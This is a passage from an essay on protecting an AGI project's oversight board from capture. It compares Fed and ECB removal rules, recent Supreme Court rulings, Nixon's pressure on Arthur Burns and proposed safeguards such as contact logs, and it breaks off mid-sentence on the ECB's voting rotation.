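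Another drawback of short terms is that a member with three and a half years to serve will soon need a new job, and for an AI expert the obvious employers are the project itself and companies that do business with it. The charter could forbid such work for some years afterward, as the Fed's rules do for governors who leave early, but this would discourage some good candidates. A 14-year post is more likely to be a member's last job.

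Outdated knowledge among board members is easier to fix than a captured board. Members with long terms can hire specialists, commission outside tests and take regular training, much as Fed governors rely on a large staff of economists. The specialists would have to work for the board, because members cannot easily challenge the project's engineers if they depend on them for explanations.

### Who appoints the members

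The table assumes a single appointer, which is the simplest arrangement and the easiest to capture. If one person fills every seat, staggered terms only delay that person's control of the board.

Requiring a second body's consent, as with Senate confirmation of Fed governors, lets that body reject unsuitable nominees but can also produce deadlock. A Fed governor whose term has expired stays until a successor arrives, which keeps the seat filled during a dispute over the replacement, but a governor who resigns leaves the seat empty.

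The EU's national leaders appoint the ECB's Executive Board by a qualified majority, after finance ministers make a recommendation and consult the European Parliament and the Governing Council. No government can fill a seat alone, though leaders bargain over which country gets which post.

Another possibility is to divide the seats among several appointers. If a legislature filled three of the seven seats and a court and a scientific academy filled two each, none of them could gain a majority alone, even if the board replaced a member every six months. But members might act as delegates of whoever chose them, and two appointers could still cooperate to take over the board.

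A nominating list limits the appointer's choice without removing it. Missouri has selected its senior judges this way since 1940. A commission of lawyers, citizens and a judge sends the governor three names, and if the governor does not choose one within 60 days, the commission does. In Missouri, the governor picks the citizens on the commission and the state's lawyers elect the lawyers. A similar commission for an AGI board could exclude unqualified loyalists and prevent long vacancies. Its membership would matter a great deal, because a commission elected by AI researchers might favour the industry that employs them.

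All these capture times also assume that the appointer must wait for seats to open. An appointer who could dismiss members at will could replace the whole board in a day, however long the members' terms were.

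## Removal only for cause

A single clause in section 242 of title 12 of the US Code protects the Fed's governors from early dismissal. They serve their full terms "unless sooner removed for cause by the President". Under a rule of *for-cause removal* like this one, the appointer can dismiss a member only for a legally sufficient reason, which does not include a disagreement about policy. Congress included the clause in the 1913 law that created the Fed, dropped it in 1933 and restored it in 1935.

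The statute does not define "cause" or set out a procedure for establishing it. This mattered little for more than a century, because no president tried to dismiss a governor until Donald Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook in August 2025. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled on her case and on a similar one from another agency. It ended the protection for most agency heads but kept it for the Fed's governors.

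### How most agencies lost their protection

In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer fraud. Humphrey died a few months later, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary and won. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court reasoned that the FTC's work resembled that of a legislature or a court, so Congress could limit the President's power to dismiss its members. Courts later applied the ruling broadly to other boards with several members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

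Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners in March 2025, telling them only that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court decided against her 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

According to the law firm Paul Weiss, Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned in the majority opinion that Article II of the Constitution gives the executive power to the President, who must see that officials carry out the law faithfully. The President can be responsible for their work only if he can dismiss them. Roberts also argued that the First Congress accepted in 1789 that the President could dismiss the heads of departments. The modern FTC writes rules, brings cases against companies and decides some of those cases itself, and Roberts considered all of this executive work. Congress had designed many agencies expecting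 the 1935 ruling to protect them, but the Court called that reliance "precisely the problem", according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues called the decision "egregiously wrong" and argued that Congress and presidents had accepted limits on removal for 140 years. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, noted that Congress gave these agencies the power to make rules and decide cases when it thought they would be independent, and that the President can now direct how they use that power. He wondered whether Congress would have given them so much power if it had foreseen this.

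The majority did not decide whether Congress may still restrict the removal of judges on specialised bodies such as the Tax Court, or of officials whose work the executive branch has not traditionally done. It gave the Fed as a possible example of the second group.

### What the Court decided about Lisa Cook

The dispute over Cook began on 20 August 2025, when the head of the federal housing finance agency published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. Less than half an hour later, Trump demanded her resignation on social media, and five days after that he posted a letter dismissing her. His letter relied on two mortgages from 2021, before she joined the Fed. According to Brookings, she was accused of declaring, within two weeks, that a home in Ann Arbor and another in Atlanta would each be her principal residence for at least a year. Banks often charge less for loans on a principal residence.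 Her lawyers call it an "inadvertent error" and say that other documents described one property as a holiday home, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort*. Prosecutors had not charged her by October 2026.

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook could keep her post while her lawsuit continued. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the opinion.

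The government argued that the President alone decides what counts as cause, so no court may review his decision. Roberts agreed that, apart from impeachment by Congress, only the President can choose to dismiss a governor, but said that judges have to interpret the word "cause" as they would any other word in a statute. Congress could have barred them from doing so but had not.

The two sides also disagreed about how serious a cause must be. The government argued that any concern about a governor's "conduct, ability, fitness, or competence" was enough. Cook argued that "cause" covered only inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance in office and ineligibility for the post. Roberts rejected both definitions and required a "substantial threshold". He wrote that a court should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the governor's work, and whether it shows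 that the governor is unfit or the President simply wants someone "more congenial". He added that if any past mistake could justify a dismissal, governors would have this in mind whenever they spoke or voted.

Daniel Tarullo, a former governor, told Harvard Law School that this was a strong rejection of the claim that the President may judge the cause for himself. But the Court did not define the threshold further. Nobody yet knows whether a false statement that a governor made on a private mortgage application before taking office would meet it.

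The government next argued that a court could at most award Cook back pay after the lawsuit ended. The majority disagreed and held that judges may keep a governor in office during the lawsuit. This matters for any board whose decisions are hard to reverse. Humphrey's executor recovered his salary, but Humphrey had already lost his chance to vote. Similarly, an unlawfully dismissed member of an AGI project's board would gain little from winning a lawsuit two years after the project had released a dangerous system.

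Roberts then decided the case on procedure. Supreme Court rulings from 1901 and 1903 had established that an official with a fixed term and protection from removal must receive notice of the charges and a hearing. Congress knew of this rule when it wrote the Federal Reserve Act, so Cook should have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. An exchange of documents would have met this requirement, but a social media post that read "Cook must resign, now!!!" did not.

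The Court had to explain why the Fed's protection was constitutional when the FTC's was not. The government had not challenged the Fed's protection, but Justice Clarence Thomas did in his dissent. Roberts answered that the Fed continues a tradition of keeping monetary policy away from political interference. The founding generation put the First Bank of the United States, created in 1791, under directors who answered only to private shareholders. At the Second Bank, which Congress chartered in 1816, the President appointed just five of the 25 directors.

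### Objections to the Fed's exception

Thomas replied that the early banks were businesses with no government power. They did not regulate other banks or officially set monetary policy, but the Fed's Board can ban people from the banking industry and limit debit card fees. He argued that if officials with executive power must be removable at will, so must Cook. He also pointed out that the Federal Reserve Act does not explicitly require notice and a hearing, while dozens of other statutes do, including one that Congress passed a month before it restored the Fed's clause.

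The underlying objection is democratic. Thomas accused the majority of preferring rule by experts to the government by the people that the framers had chosen. Anyone proposing an insulated AGI board has to answer the same charge.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, which makes her criticism of *Cook* harder to dismiss. Under *Slaughter*, an agency exercises executive power, and must be under the President's control, whenever it enforces a law against private parties. "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" she asked. The Fed regulates private banks, and she doubted that all of its regulatory powers were closely connected to monetary policy. She said the *Cook* majority had not explained whether those powers were too old to question, or whether other agencies might also qualify for an exception. She objected that the Court had settled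 a huge question in a few paragraphs when neither side had raised it, but she did not say that the Fed's protection was unconstitutional.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, also thought the Court had decided too much too early. It had held the case for more than 280 days, and the file still did not contain the disputed mortgage applications.

Liberal judges had noticed the same inconsistency. In a 2025 dissent quoted in Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the Fed's independence had the same constitutional basis as other agencies' independence. She wanted to keep the protections that Thomas wanted to end for all of them. Just Security, a legal journal, asks why the Court did not also look for historical parallels to the FTC, and how closely a modern agency has to resemble an early one.

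Justice Brett Kavanaugh gave the most practical defence of the exception. He argued that leaving the Fed's status open after *Slaughter* could have caused confusion over whether the President could dismiss several governors at once, and turmoil in the world economy. This is a good reason to settle the question quickly, but it does not explain why the Constitution treats the Fed differently from the FTC. Still, the exception looks fairly secure for now, since five justices endorsed it and only Thomas rejected it outright.

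Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* points out that the Court did not say whether the President may dismiss the Reserve Bank presidents.

### The committee of inquiry

A footnote in *Cook* left Trump free to try again if he followed the proper procedure. On 9 October 2026 the White House published a memorandum that set up a "committee of inquiry" to investigate Cook and report whether there was cause to dismiss her. The name comes from a committee that President William Howard Taft convened before dismissing two members of a customs board. Roberts had mentioned Taft's committee in his opinion as an example of more formality than the law requires.

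The committee has three members. Kevin Hassett is Trump's top economic adviser and has often repeated Trump's criticisms of the Fed. Trump appointed Andrea Lucas to lead the agency that handles discrimination at work, and has chosen Keith Sonderling to be labour secretary. All three owe their positions to Trump, who made the accusation and can probably dismiss any of them at will.

The original plan was for a closed four-hour hearing at the White House on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry*. The White House later moved the hearing to 14 December. After the hearing, the committee must submit findings of fact, conclusions of law and a recommendation, according to the National Law Review's *Trump Committee to Hold Hearing on Possible Removal of Lisa D. Cook*.

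PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026) reports that in October Cook's lawyers called the panel "demonstrably biased" but did not rule out attending. On 17 November they released a letter refusing, which called the panel "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision", according to the Los Angeles Times. The White House had already warned that the committee might draw "adverse inferences" from her absence. *Fed-Gouverneurin Lisa Cook*, a German investor site's report of 23 November, adds that she would attend if the administration took a senior economic adviser off the panel and changed the rules on disclosing evidence. The White House says the hearing is fair.

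Cook was still in office in late November. On 20 November she called for further interest rate rises, so the threat had not visibly softened her position. Both sides have asked the judge to pause her lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026).

The committee shows how a president can formally satisfy a procedural rule and still control the outcome. The Supreme Court required an explanation, a way to respond and a deadline, but it did not require that anyone neutral hear the response. Trump made the accusation, picked the panel and will make the final decision. Cook would make the hearing look more legitimate by attending, but if she stays away, the government can argue that she refused her chance to respond.

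Her main remaining protection is a judge's review of the cause itself. The Supreme Court described that review as deferential but added that judges do not have to be naive. A judge might therefore treat the choice of panel as evidence that the mortgages are a pretext, though it is uncertain how much weight that evidence would carry.

If Trump succeeds, the board will have three of his appointees and three other governors until someone fills Cook's seat. The new Senate, with its Democratic majority, meets on 3 January 2027, so a replacement who needed Republican votes would have to win confirmation within three weeks of the hearing.

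### The European rule

In the euro area, a court outside the country has the last word on the dismissal of a national central bank governor. Article 14.2 of the statute that governs the ECB and the national banks allows dismissal only if the governor no longer meets the conditions for doing the job or is guilty of serious misconduct. Either the governor or the ECB's Governing Council can challenge the dismissal at the European Union's Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

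The Court of Justice first applied this rule to Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of Latvia's central bank. Latvia's anti-corruption office detained him in February 2018 on suspicion of taking a bribe, then released him on bail but barred him from working as governor. He and the ECB both went to the Court.

Latvia argued that it had only suspended the governor, so the rule on dismissal did not apply. The Court disagreed in February 2019, because otherwise a government could sideline a governor indefinitely with one temporary ban after another. It then found that Latvia had not supplied enough evidence of serious misconduct and annulled the ban. This was unusual, because the Court normally declares that a country has broken EU law and leaves the country to correct its own decision.

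Rimšēvičs returned to work and his term ended that December. In December 2023 a Latvian court convicted him of bribery and sentenced him to six years in prison, a verdict he could appeal. The Court of Justice had found only that Latvia failed to prove its case to an outside judge, not that he was innocent. Still, the episode shows that strong protection will sometimes keep a guilty person in office.

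The ECB's Executive Board members have even stronger protection. Only the Court of Justice can force one of them to retire, and only at the request of the Governing Council or the Executive Board itself, so a head of government who dislikes their decisions cannot start the process.

### Would the protection survive in a US government project?

No court has considered a board for a government AGI project, but the two American rulings suggest that its legal prospects are poor. Such a board would probably decide which companies could use the system and on what conditions, and might license or restrict private rivals. Under *Slaughter*, enforcing a law against private parties in this way is executive work. If the armed forces used the system, the President could also invoke his powers as commander-in-chief.

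The board would then need an exception like the Fed's. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts may look for precedents from the founding era when they judge other removal protections. Lawyers for an AGI board would struggle to find one. They might cite the Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, which bought back government debt and included the Vice President and the Chief Justice, neither of whom the President could dismiss. But that commission managed public finances, so the precedent would still concern money and banking.

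Congress could not safely solve the problem by giving the job to the Fed. In another footnote in *Cook*, Roberts warned that the ruling did not mean Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

A more promising design would make the board resemble a court. It would hear evidence for and against each release and rule on it, while a separate agency ran the project. This might work, because the Supreme Court has left open whether Congress may protect Tax Court judges from removal without cause. But the same justices treated the FTC's decisions in individual cases as executive.

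Congress could also copy the First Bank and charter a private company with a minority government stake. But the Court ruled in 2015 that Amtrak, the passenger railway, counts as part of the government for constitutional purposes because the government controls it, even though Congress labeled it a private company in its founding law. A truly private project would avoid this problem, but its directors would answer to shareholders who might profit from an early release.

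The worst result would be for a court to strike out the removal clause and leave the rest of the law in place. The President would then control a board to which Congress had given great power on the understanding that it would be independent of him. To prevent this, Congress could provide that the board loses its authority to approve new systems if its members lose their protection from removal. A president who wanted a new system released would then gain nothing by challenging the clause, but anyone who wanted to stop the project would have a reason to challenge it.

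### Treaties, trusts and company charters

Protection does not have to come from an ordinary law. The table compares the Fed's arrangement with three alternatives.

| Source of protection | Who can dismiss a member | Who reviews the reason | What it takes to change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| US statute, as at the Fed | The President | US federal courts | An act of Congress |
| Treaty, as for euro-area governors | National authorities | The EU's Court of Justice | The agreement of every member state |
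| Private trust | Whoever the trust deed names, or a court | The courts that supervise trusts | Whatever the deed requires |
| Charter of a Delaware company with staggered terms | The shareholders | Delaware's courts | A proposal by the board and a shareholder vote |

A treaty gives the best protection against a single government, because that government cannot rewrite the rule alone. But a treaty cannot override the US Constitution, so American officials on a treaty board might still be removable at will. An international organisation whose board members were not US officials would be more likely to protect them from removal. Even then, a government can withdraw from a treaty or ignore a foreign court. Latvia had strong reasons to obey the EU's court, since it depends on the EU for its currency and much of its trade. A country that hosted a dominant AGI project might need its partners much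 less.

Article II does not limit how private organisations protect their directors. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has a for-cause rule. Shareholders can normally dismiss directors without cause, but they need cause if the directors' terms are staggered, unless the charter provides otherwise. In *Campbell v. Loew's* (1957), a Delaware court held that directors must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. It also held that a director's wish to take control of the company was not cause, but that a campaign of harassment against its managers could be.

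Delaware allows at most three groups of directors with staggered terms, so a new majority owner can usually take over the board after two annual meetings. A trust with the right to choose directors, such as Anthropic's, can take this power away from shareholders. The trust's strength depends on who appoints the trustees and who can amend the deed. Neither a trust nor a charter offers much protection from a government, which can change the law or take over the project.

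### What should count as cause

Cook's case shows the danger of leaving "cause" undefined. Her lawyers and the government each offered a plausible meaning, and the term remains unsettled even after the Supreme Court's ruling. The founders of an AGI board could write a definition before anyone knew whom it would protect.

| Cause for dismissal | Not cause for dismissal |
|---|---|
| Taking money or the promise of a job from anyone with a stake in the board's decisions | Voting to halt training or refuse a release, whatever it costs the project |
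| Hiding a conflict of interest | Disagreeing with the appointer, the executives or the rest of the board |
| Giving secrets to outsiders, such as the files needed to run a model | Lawfully warning the public or a legislature about a danger |
| Repeatedly missing meetings, or voting without looking at the safety evidence | Making a careful judgement that turns out to be wrong |
| An illness that leaves the member unable to work for a long time | Private conduct that has no bearing on the member's fitness for the job |

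If an appointer could dismiss members for bad judgement, any unpopular halt would be grounds for dismissal, because nobody can prove that an unreleased system would have caused a disaster. Some people will still find it too generous to protect wrong judgements. Katz and Miran already object to it at the Fed, and a mistake about AGI could be much worse than a bout of inflation. The protection doesn't cover neglect, such as approving a system without looking at the test results, which an outsider can check from the records.

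Conduct from before the appointment is harder to classify. The first judge in Cook's case thought it could never be cause. That rule would protect a member who had secretly worked for a hostile government, but the opposite rule would encourage appointers to search decades of private records for an excuse to remove a member. A compromise would be to count earlier conduct only if the member hid it during selection and it would have been serious enough to block the appointment.

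The definition will achieve little if the accuser also decides the case. The charter could instead have a panel of three retired judges decide it, drawn by lot from a list that several institutions agreed on before any dispute arose. The accuser would have to prove the charge to the panel, and the member would see all the evidence.

Members should normally keep their vote while a removal case is pending, as Cook has. An AGI board may need an exception, because a member who is selling secrets could do irreversible damage within days. The panel could suspend such a member for up to 30 days, and a substitute the board had chosen in advance would fill the seat. The appointer should have no say in the suspension or the substitute, since they could otherwise time a suspension to change the result of a vote on whether to release a system.

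These rules would apply only to dismissal, not to pressure to resign. Cook has spent more than a year defending herself against the President's accusations, and a less determined governor might have resigned.

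## Informal pressure: Nixon, Arthur Burns and later cases

An appointer who cannot dismiss a board's members can still pressure them in private and attack them in public. Richard Nixon did both to Arthur Burns, the chair of the Fed, because he wanted cheap credit before the November 1972 presidential election. Historians know an unusual amount about the episode because Nixon secretly taped his conversations and Burns kept a diary. Nixon did not breach the Fed's legal protections. He did not dismiss any governors or change any laws, and Fed officials voted for the rate cuts themselves.

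### Nixon's campaign

Burns was a respected economist and a loyal Republican. In March 1960, when Nixon was vice-president and running for president, Burns warned him that the economy would probably weaken before the election and urged looser credit and more military spending. President Eisenhower's cabinet rejected the idea. Nixon lost and partly blamed rising unemployment.

Nixon chose Burns to lead the Fed in October 1969. *How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns* (Abrams, 2006) quotes White House aide John Ehrlichman's account of a meeting soon afterwards. In that account, Nixon said he was counting on Burns "to keep us out of a recession" and laughed at "the myth of the autonomous Fed". He told Burns to send messages through Ehrlichman because appearances would matter.

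Burns began to ease policy at his first FOMC meeting, in February 1970. *Political Constraints on Monetary Policy During the Great Inflation* (Weise, 2008) reconstructs the meeting from the minutes. The staff offered a choice between keeping the federal funds rate just above 9 per cent and letting it fall modestly. Only one member argued for the lower rate, but Burns announced a consensus close to that option and won a split vote. By December the rate was just under 5 per cent.

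In January 1971 Burns asked the committee to speed up money growth, partly to restore the administration's confidence in the Fed. He feared that Nixon would otherwise turn to inflationary spending. In March he wrote in his diary that "the President will do anything to be reelected".

The White House then turned on Burns. William Safire, a Nixon speechwriter, later described a steady stream of anonymous leaks to the press. One was a false story that Burns wanted a large pay rise, when he had suggested a pay cut. Another was about a proposal to enlarge the Fed's Board so that Nixon could appoint more of its members.

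The tapes that Abrams transcribed begin that October, when Nixon told Burns that he did not want to "go out of town fast", apparently meaning lose the election. Burns replied that the banks already had "lots of liquidity" and worried that he could lose control of his Board.

Burns sounded different two months later, when he phoned Nixon on 10 December to report a cut in the discount rate. He said he wanted the cut to put the FOMC "on notice" that he expected more aggressive steps at its next meeting. Nixon advised him to "kick 'em in the rump a little". Four days later the committee voted unanimously for easier policy, but two members recorded their reluctance and the vice-chair, Alfred Hayes, urged great caution. By then, only four of the twelve Reserve Banks had adopted the lower discount rate.

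On Christmas Eve Nixon and his budget director, George Shultz, discussed how much further they could push Burns. Shultz was pleased that someone had reminded Burns how appointments to the Board work, "so that he sees that he doesn't have complete control".

In January 1972 Burns called the FOMC together a week early because money growth had slowed, and by early February the federal funds rate was about 3¼ per cent. Nixon still distrusted him. On 14 February he told aides that "war is going to be declared" if Burns did not cooperate, and later that day he told Burns, "I really don't care what you do in April". Nixon knew that monetary policy works with a delay, so a rate rise after April would probably not hurt him in the November election.

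The table uses Abrams's figures. M1 consists mainly of cash and current accounts, and M2 adds savings deposits.

| Year | Federal funds rate at start of year | M1 growth | M2 growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 8.7% | 4.5% | 7.4% | 5.3% |
| 1971 | 4.8% | 6.8% | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| 1972 | 4.1% | 7.6% (first half, annual rate) | 11.7% (first half, annual rate) | 3.6% |

Nixon won the 1972 election by a landslide. Inflation had stayed low until then partly because he imposed wage and price controls in August 1971. He removed them in stages during 1973. Inflation reached 9.6 per cent that year and 11.8 per cent in 1974, when higher oil prices also contributed.

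### Did the pressure work?

Abrams and Butkiewicz (2012), in *The Political Business Cycle*, conclude from the tapes that Nixon manipulated Burns into creating a boom and knowingly accepted long-term damage to the economy in return for re-election. But Abrams's earlier article leaves open whether Burns gave way or acted on his own economic beliefs.

Those beliefs would have pointed him in the same direction. Robert Hetzel argued in *Arthur Burns and Inflation* (1998) that Burns hated inflation but thought it came from special factors largely outside the Fed's control. According to The Wilson Quarterly's summary of Hetzel's article, *How Inflation Whipped Us*, Burns mainly blamed powerful trade unions for winning excessive pay rises. Economists call this a cost-push theory of inflation. In a June 1971 memo to Nixon, quoted in Taylor (2021), Burns wrote that "the structure of the economy" had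 changed profoundly.

If unions cause inflation, price controls are a sensible remedy, and the central bank can focus on unemployment. Burns had called for controls since May 1970, when Nixon still opposed them, so he did not simply repeat what the president wanted to hear.

Burns gave another explanation after leaving office, in his 1979 lecture "The Anguish of Central Banking". He said the Fed could have ended inflation at any time, but was "caught up in the philosophic and political currents". Congress and the public wanted jobs and new benefits, and the Fed had to put much of its effort into resisting laws that would have weakened it. This account served Burns's interests because it spread the blame across the whole country. But Weise finds the same worries in the minutes from the 1970s, which were recorded long before Burns needed to defend his record.

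The economist Athanasios Orphanides argues that the Fed's staff made an honest mistake in overestimating the economy's spare capacity, which led the committee to think it could reduce unemployment without pushing up prices. In May 1972, for example, the staff welcomed a forecast of 8 per cent growth because it would put idle workers and factories to use.

Some evidence casts doubt on this mistake as the main cause of the easing in late 1971. Christina and David Romer estimated how far the Fed's interest rate changes departed from its usual response to its own forecasts. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, reports that for the last quarter of 1971 they found an easing of more than 1.5 percentage points that the forecasts don't explain. Because the calculation uses the forecasts the Fed had at the time, it already allows for many of the errors in them.

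The committee's votes support the same conclusion. Between Burns's arrival and the 1972 election, 20 of the 22 dissenting votes were for tighter policy, and the members who cast them had the same staff estimates as Burns. After the election, 12 of the 17 dissents were for easier policy.

Burns began easing 18 months before the price controls existed, so they cannot explain why he began. His belief that unions caused inflation could, which makes the effect of political pressure harder to isolate. But in 1957 he had written that inflation "is not an act of God", and he credited tight control of the money supply with preventing it. He may have changed his mind by 1970, or political pressure may have led him to set aside what he knew.

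In December 1971 Burns warned the FOMC that people were asking whether the Fed was trying to defeat the administration's economic programme. This is good evidence that politics influenced the decision. But Burns never admits in his diary that he changed policy for Nixon, and Drechsel concedes that the diary contains no "smoking gun". Burns had a respectable economic reason for most of what Nixon wanted, and he may not have known himself whether he was acting on economic or political grounds.

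Democracy Journal's *Rethinking Arthur Burns* defends him on different grounds. It argues that interest rate decisions always help some people and hurt others, and that Burns was right to treat them as one part of a wider government effort against inflation. A board that never spoke to the government would make worse decisions, since ministers control taxes and spending. But this defence applies better to open cooperation than to private calls about an election, which other FOMC members could not take into account.

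### Counting contacts between presidents and the Fed

Drechsel tried to measure how political pressure affects prices. He went through the daily schedules of every president from Franklin Roosevelt to Barack Obama and found more than 800 contacts with Fed officials between 1933 and 2016, including meetings, phone calls and meals. Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six. Presidents averaged three contacts a quarter, but Nixon and Burns were in contact 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971.

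A president may call the Fed about a recession without wanting to influence policy, so a simple comparison of contacts with inflation would be misleading. Drechsel therefore uses a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each variable from the past values of all of them. His variables are the number of contacts, a short-term interest rate, prices, output, government spending and the budget deficit. He attributes the movements that the equations do not predict to different causes, or "shocks".

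He defines a political pressure shock as one that raises the number of contacts, lowers the interest rate and raises prices. He also requires this shock to explain more of the jump in contacts in late 1971 than all other shocks combined. He can then use the equations to estimate the amount of pressure in other years and what followed it.

A shock that adds ten contacts in a quarter lowers the interest rate by about one percentage point and leaves prices about 4 per cent higher after several years. Drechsel then considers a president who exerts half as much pressure as Nixon for six months. Nixon had 34 contacts in his most intense half-year, so this president would have 17, which would raise prices by about 7 per cent (1.7 times 4 per cent). Drechsel finds no clear gain in output or employment.

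This estimate is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2024), put the rise in prices at more than 8 per cent. In the 2026 version, the range to which Drechsel assigns a 68 per cent probability excludes a zero effect on prices in only some of the quarters after the shock. The calculation also treats all 17 contacts as pressure, though some were probably routine.

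The method also assumes that Nixon's pressure influenced Burns in 1971, so it cannot show whether the pressure did so. When Drechsel drops the requirement about late 1971, the estimated effect on prices soon centres near zero. In *Discussion*, a conference response to the paper, Handlan (2024) points to the many other shocks of the 1970s. One was Nixon's decision in August 1971 to end the dollar's link to gold. Drechsel replies that a general inflationary shock in 1971 produces only a brief rise in prices in his equations. He also gets similar results when he adds Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s.

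### The pressure on Powell

Donald Trump pressed the Fed mostly in public. Throughout 2025 he insulted Jerome Powell on social media and demanded lower interest rates. He and his aides also attacked the roughly $2.5 billion cost of renovating the Fed's headquarters, and in July Trump toured the building site with Powell in front of cameras.

On 11 January 2026 Powell said in a video statement that the Justice Department had served the Fed with subpoenas and threatened a criminal indictment over his Senate testimony about the Fed's building renovation. He called the renovation a pretext and said the real reason for the threat was that the Fed had set interest rates by its own judgement instead of following the President's wishes.

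Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate's banking committee, responded by promising to oppose every nominee to the Fed until the matter was resolved. His party had a majority of only two on the committee, so his vote could hold up Trump's choice for the next chair. Tillis was not running for re-election, which made him hard to threaten. After the Justice Department dropped the investigation in the spring, he lifted his hold, and the Senate confirmed Kevin Warsh in May.

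The FOMC cut interest rates three times in late 2025, citing a weaker job market, and left them unchanged at its first meeting after the video. As with Burns, nobody can prove that pressure played no part in the cuts, but Powell did not call the White House to promise more.

*Jawboning the Fed* (2026) measures public pressure by counting news articles about it over four decades. The pressure comes in bursts around particular confrontations, and the most prominent demands for easier policy came during Trump's two administrations. Private contacts with Trump, however, appear to have been few. According to Drechsel, the calendars of Fed chairs record only nine in his whole first term, compared with Nixon's 160. These calendars are less complete than presidents' schedules, but the gap is still very large.

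Public pressure is in some ways easier to resist than private pressure, because other people can defend the target. Tillis could act because Powell had made the subpoenas public. Hayes could not object to Burns's phone calls in December 1971 unless he knew about them. Giving way to a public attack is also embarrassing, whereas an official who gives way to private pressure can present the decision as his own.

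But public pressure can do harm even if the board resists. Drechsel finds that political pressure raises expected inflation more than an ordinary rate cut does, and suggests that this is because the pressure is visible to the public. Anyone who hopes to become chair also learns from public attacks what the president will expect.

### Pressure on an AGI board

People with a motive to steer an AGI board would have more ways to pressure it than Nixon had with the Fed. The project might depend on the government for contracts and permits, and on an investor for chips. The board would also need the chief executive's cooperation to learn what the project's systems can do. The table lists the main channels of pressure and a countermeasure for each.

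| Channel | How someone could use it | Countermeasure | Would it have worked against Nixon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private talks and flattery | A president or chief executive cultivates the chair | A contact log that also covers go-betweens | Yes, it would have exposed him |
| Threats to change the board | An owner leaks a plan to add seats | A fixed number of seats, which no one body can change | Partly: he needed Congress to add seats but could still make the threat |
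| Computing power | An investor cuts the capacity available for safety tests | Reserved capacity under the board's control | No, he did not threaten the Fed's resources |
| Contracts | A government threatens to cancel its orders if the board delays a release | Funding for the board that does not depend on sales | No, for the same reason |
| Security clearances | A government stops a critical member from seeing secret test results | An outside review before the member loses access | No, Burns did not need secret files to set interest rates |
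| Investigations and smears | Officials open a case or plant a story | Paid legal defence, and published pay and expenses | Partly: pay records would have helped disprove the story about Burns |
| Shared ideology | An appointer picks people who already agree | Several appointers and public vetting | Perhaps, if senators had weighed Burns's advice of 1960 |

A government can silence a board member without dismissing them by withdrawing their security clearance. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, later advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked his clearance, and he lost his role as a government adviser. American courts rarely question the reasons for such decisions. A private project's charter could not overrule such a decision, but it could let the member keep voting and require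 the board to announce that someone had lost access.

A contact log is the easiest of these measures to adopt and the one that best fits Nixon's methods. Seventeen contacts in a quarter, against an average of three, would have stood out even if nobody knew what Nixon and Burns had discussed. The log would have to include phone calls, meals and social events. It would also have to include conversations with aides, because Nixon planned from the start to use Ehrlichman as a messenger, and Shultz later spoke to Burns on Nixon's behalf.

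The log's timing matters as much as its coverage. The public could not read Burns's diary until 2008. An AGI board could publish its log every month and give members an up-to-date copy before each vote. Had the Fed done this, Hayes would have known on 14 December 1971 that Burns had phoned Nixon four days earlier, and he could have asked what the two men had said about interest rates. Failing to record a contact should count as hiding a conflict of interest, which would be grounds for dismissal.

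The log should not discourage all contact, because a government may know that foreign spies are trying to steal a model, and the board needs to hear this quickly. Officials could give such warnings to at least two members together. The rest of the board would receive a full note, and the public log would list only the date and names. This would also stop the chair from being the only person who knows what the government wants.

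Shared ideology is the hardest form of informal pressure to guard against, because nobody has to say anything improper. In 1960, when Burns was not at the Fed and Nixon had no power over it, Burns urged easier credit before the election. Nixon described this advice in a 1962 book, so the Senate could have read about it before confirming Burns. Abrams notes that most studies find no general tendency for the Fed to ease before presidential elections. In work with Plamen Iossifov, he found that tendency only when the president and the Fed chair belonged to the same party.

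## How the ECB shares votes among member states

Whoever appoints a whole board can fill it with people who already agree with them. This is harder at the ECB, where 21 countries each choose one member of the Governing Council. But the countries have to decide how much each appointee's vote should count, and Germany's economy is well over 100 times the size of Malta's. Several countries running an AGI project together would face the same problem.

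### How the votes rotate

Until 2015 every member of the ECB's Governing Council had one vote. EU governments had agreed in 2003 to limit the number of votes, because they expected more countries to adopt the euro and wanted the Council to still be able to act. According to the ECB's *Rotation of voting rights in the Governing Council* (2014), the limit took effect when Lithuania became the 19th country to join the euro.

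Article 10.2 of the European Union's statute for the ECB sets out the formula. The six members of the Executive Board always have a vote. To divide the other 15 votes among the national governors, the ECB ranks the countries by a score:

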